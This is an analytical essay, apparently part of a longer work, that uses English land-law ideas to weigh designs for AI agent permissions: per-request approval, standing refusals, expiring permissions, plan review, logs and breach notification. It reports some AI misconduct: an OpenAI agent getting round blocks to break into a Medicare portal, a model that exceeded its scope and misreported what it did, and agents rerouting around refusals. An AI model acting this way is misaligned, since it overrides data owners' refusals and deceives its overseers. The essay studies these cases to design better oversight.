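Suppose a woman's AI assistant asks for permission 200 times a day and she takes 10 seconds to answer each request. She would spend about 33 minutes a day answering, or 11 hours 40 minutes in a month of 21 working days.

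If silence counts as consent, a person who uses 40 AI services isn't interrupted, but she has to find out for herself what each one is doing. Checking each service for 5 minutes a month takes 200 minutes, and she still misses whatever the services don't disclose.

She has fewer questions to answer if systems may act only within recorded permissions. If her permissions cover 190 of the 200 daily requests, answering the other ten at 30 seconds each takes 5 minutes a day. Rereading the permissions for 40 services once a year, at 5 minutes each, adds about 17 minutes a month.

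| Rule | Illustrative assumptions | Time per month | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before crossing | 200 requests a day, 10 seconds each | 11 hours 40 minutes | A harmful request that she approves without understanding it |
| Cross unless someone objects | 40 services, 5 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | Anything a service does not disclose |
| Cross only within a recorded permission | 10 requests a day, 30 seconds each, and a yearly review of 40 services | About 2 hours | Anything that an old or badly worded permission allows |

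All these numbers are illustrative, and the last row leaves out the time she needs to write the permissions in the first place.

Two hundred requests a day is plausible for a programmer. According to Anthropic, users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Over five days that is four hours a day, so 200 requests would be one every 72 seconds.

Ten seconds is harder to defend, because some requests are long commands or give only the name of a script, which doesn't show what the script will do. If she needed a minute to understand each request, she would spend 200 minutes a day, as long as the 40 services take in a month. The owners of the imaginary farm in Gloucestershire needed two hours a year to inspect their signs.

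### How people answer permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to see whether people notice a harmful command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. At one request every 72 seconds, the woman with the assistant would reach her fiftieth after an hour.

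Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default on several plans. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than a programmer at work. Those who got through more than 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Even so, a real user would have to be several times more alert than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

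Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, perhaps to suit different kinds of work. A model also graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

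Many users stop answering permission requests. By June 2026, 62% had either turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can control almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows nearly everything.

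The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The data covered all interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text. Anthropic thought the gradual rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but added that some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asks about every action by default.

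*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work in software, is more sceptical. It warns that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. The interviews offer evidence about motives, which Anthropic's usage data cannot show, but not about how common each motive is.

The motive for approving matters if a designer wants an assistant to learn from past approvals and ask less often. If 500 approvals that the woman clicked while tired gave the assistant authority to act alone, she would lose control through habit, much as a landowner can by tolerating use of the land. She would also lose it far faster than prescription allows, because she could click 500 times in three days.

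*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and computer files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval had not explained what would happen to the files. Some reports involved both. People accepted the risk of automatic approval because otherwise they might face hundreds of requests in a session. The sample contains only sessions that went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

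The choice between too many permission requests and too little control is common. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed research proposals and five commercial agents, and found that the main alternative to repeated requests was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. It also cites older research on privacy fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

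Most of this evidence concerns programmers, who can at least read a command if they take the time. Someone who uses an agent to book travel or manage a bank account may understand its requests better, because they are in ordinary language, or may know much less about their possible consequences.

### A crossing that nobody could object to

Answering an agent's requests carefully doesn't help if the agent never asks the person whose boundary it crosses. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines in June 2026. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved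 non-public data.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June, though it was already early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after 18 June, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the same notification date and says Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was disappointed by the delay.

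OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. Its security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

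The known harm was limited. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed at that stage to have been accessed.

Albanese said that blocks on the portal were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way round them. English property law would not count the next 84 days against a landowner in that position, because use by force or in secret does not help establish a right. A rule that lets AI systems in unless someone objects would need the same exceptions. Those exceptions would preserve the government's right to complain, but they would not have kept the agent out, and the government could not complain about an intrusion it had not detected.

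An agent can also exceed a permission it has. OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

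Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could carry on with a task without asking, and in some cases turn to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It had also become less likely to leave a task unfinished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles. Both articles rely on a *Wall Street Journal* report and neither gives a failure rate, so they don't show how often a user would have met the problem. OpenAI found it before release, but a person who had given that model a narrow permission would still have needed a way to check that the model stayed within it.

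### Refusing once instead of every time

The simplest way to reduce checking is to let people refuse a whole kind of action in advance. A standing refusal works like the sign at the Keighley car park, which made parking contentious for as long as it stayed up, so nobody had to confront each driver.

Claude Code has something similar. Its automated check is designed never to approve what Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own refusals.

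The comparison fails because a sign can protect a landowner's legal rights even if everybody ignores it. The fish and chip shop's customers kept parking despite the sign, and the shopkeepers' claim to a parking right still failed. A person who tells an AI system not to publish her medical records wants them to stay private. A later ruling that it had no right to publish them is a poor substitute, so the software has to enforce her refusal.

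A refusal also has to cover other routes to the same result. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The person could not tell whether it still kept to the limit. At Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped it. A refusal that names the harmful result, such as "do not make this report public", works better than one that lists forbidden websites. Similarly, the sign in Keighley mentioned only parking, which left the owners exposed to a claim to a right to walk there.

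People may find it easier to describe results than commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without a professional software background can set reusable limits in plain language, and compares those limits with individual approvals and automated review. It also raises the problem that a rule written in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, if a woman forbids her AI assistant to share her address, it may be unable to order her a taxi.

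A refusal in her own assistant also has no effect on an agent that belongs to somebody else. A sign at a field gate applies to everybody who comes in, but an outside agent may get past even a refusal it has encountered, as the Medicare portal's blocks show.

### Permissions that run out

A permission with an end date is like the innkeeper's yearly licence to take carts through his yard. An assistant's access to the woman's calendar could end after 90 days unless she renewed it.

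A landowner can be at risk when a licence ends, because use that continues afterwards can become a right, as it did in *London Tara*. An AI system should lose access when its permission ends, and nothing it does afterwards should give it further authority. The user can then safely forget the end date, unlike an English landowner, who has to remember to renew a highway declaration to stay protected.

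Permissions that expire quickly bring back some of the work they are supposed to save. If she has 120 permissions and each lasts 30 days, she has to decide on about 1,460 renewals a year, which takes about four hours at 10 seconds each. If she renews them as readily as people approve commands, the renewals will give her little protection. A designer could let a permission to read the weather forecast last for years but make one to send money expire after each task.

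*How Agents Ask for Permission* found that the commercial agents were better than the research proposals at letting users change permissions over time. But users still had to do most of the work, because the agents relied on asking them.

### Asking about a plan instead of every step

An assistant could also present its whole plan for a task and ask for approval once. An English highway deposit similarly uses one map to cover every way across the owner's land.

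People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they want the software built differently, not because they have spotted a danger. The experiment with the 1,053 testers used a single dangerous command, so it does not show whether people would notice the same command inside a plan of thirty steps.

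The land on a deposited map stays where it is, but an agent often has to change its plan when something goes wrong. If the woman has approved a plan to copy files to one server and that server is full, her approval should not cover a different server, so the agent would have to ask her again.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes several tools that operators can combine, including plan review, warnings about irreversible actions and the ability to redirect an agent partway through a task. It also cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. That would save a lot of time, but somebody has to decide which actions are important enough. If the agent decides, the reviewer won't see the actions it wrongly judges unimportant.

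According to the same document, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. A plan should therefore list irreversible steps separately and state their effects, so she does not have to find them in a paragraph that makes the whole task sound routine.

### Logs that the agent does not write

A plain log lets a person check later what an agent did. The closest legal equivalent is the council's register of highway deposits.

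The council, not the landowner, keeps that register. An agent's description of its own work is less reliable, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The software that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The log should describe each effect in ordinary words, such as "deleted 14 photographs", because a list of commands would be as hard to understand as the original requests.

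English law lets a landowner's deposit defeat a claim by walkers who never looked at the register. A designer should not give a log the same effect. If an entry counted as notice to the woman, and a month without complaint as her consent, she would have to read every log to protect herself, so a tool meant to help her would add to her work.

People can leave some of the reading to others, just as the Ramblers read highway deposits for people who have never heard of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the work they approve. It also proposes watching whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who don't have probably stopped reviewing. A company can organise these measures more easily than one person using an AI assistant at home.

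**Example – fewer questions from the same assistant**

The woman's assistant still needs 200 decisions a day. Her standing refusals settle 20 of them, and permissions that last 90 days settle another 130. The assistant groups the remaining 50 into five plans, and she spends two minutes on each plan.

Checking the plans takes her 10 minutes a day, or 3 hours 30 minutes a month. She also reads a log for 5 minutes a week and renews 40 permissions about four times a year, at 30 seconds each. The total is about four hours a month, compared with 11 hours 40 minutes for answering every request. She has 12 times as long to think about each plan as she had for each command. But if one of her permissions is too broad, she may not find out until she reads the log.

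### Making the operator tell people

The Australian government would not have learned from any of these measures that an agent had broken into its portal. After an intrusion like that, the company operating the agent has to tell the people affected.

English landowners already have a similar duty to tell their neighbours before they register a light obstruction notice. A landowner knows what he is about to do, so it is reasonable to make him tell the neighbours instead of expecting them to watch the register.

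An AI company may not know what its agent has done. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia on 12 August, the government would have learned of the breach about four weeks sooner, but still about eight weeks after it happened. A duty to notify must therefore come with a duty to monitor. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. OpenAI also said it would support mandatory disclosure.

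Australia has not yet decided what reporting duty AI companies will have. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as saying only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

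How much checking the duty saves will depend on details such as who receives the report and how. A report to a government department may never reach a hospital or a householder whose files an agent opened. Connecticut's easement law requires an owner to have an officer serve the notice on the user, so an email to a general inbox would not be enough. An AI company could at least find a named contact and ask them to confirm that the message arrived.

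Unlike neighbours who receive a light obstruction notice, people who receive a notice about an AI agent should not have to act by a deadline to keep their protection. They may need to change a password or close a security hole quickly, but even if they do nothing, the agent should still have no permission to come back.
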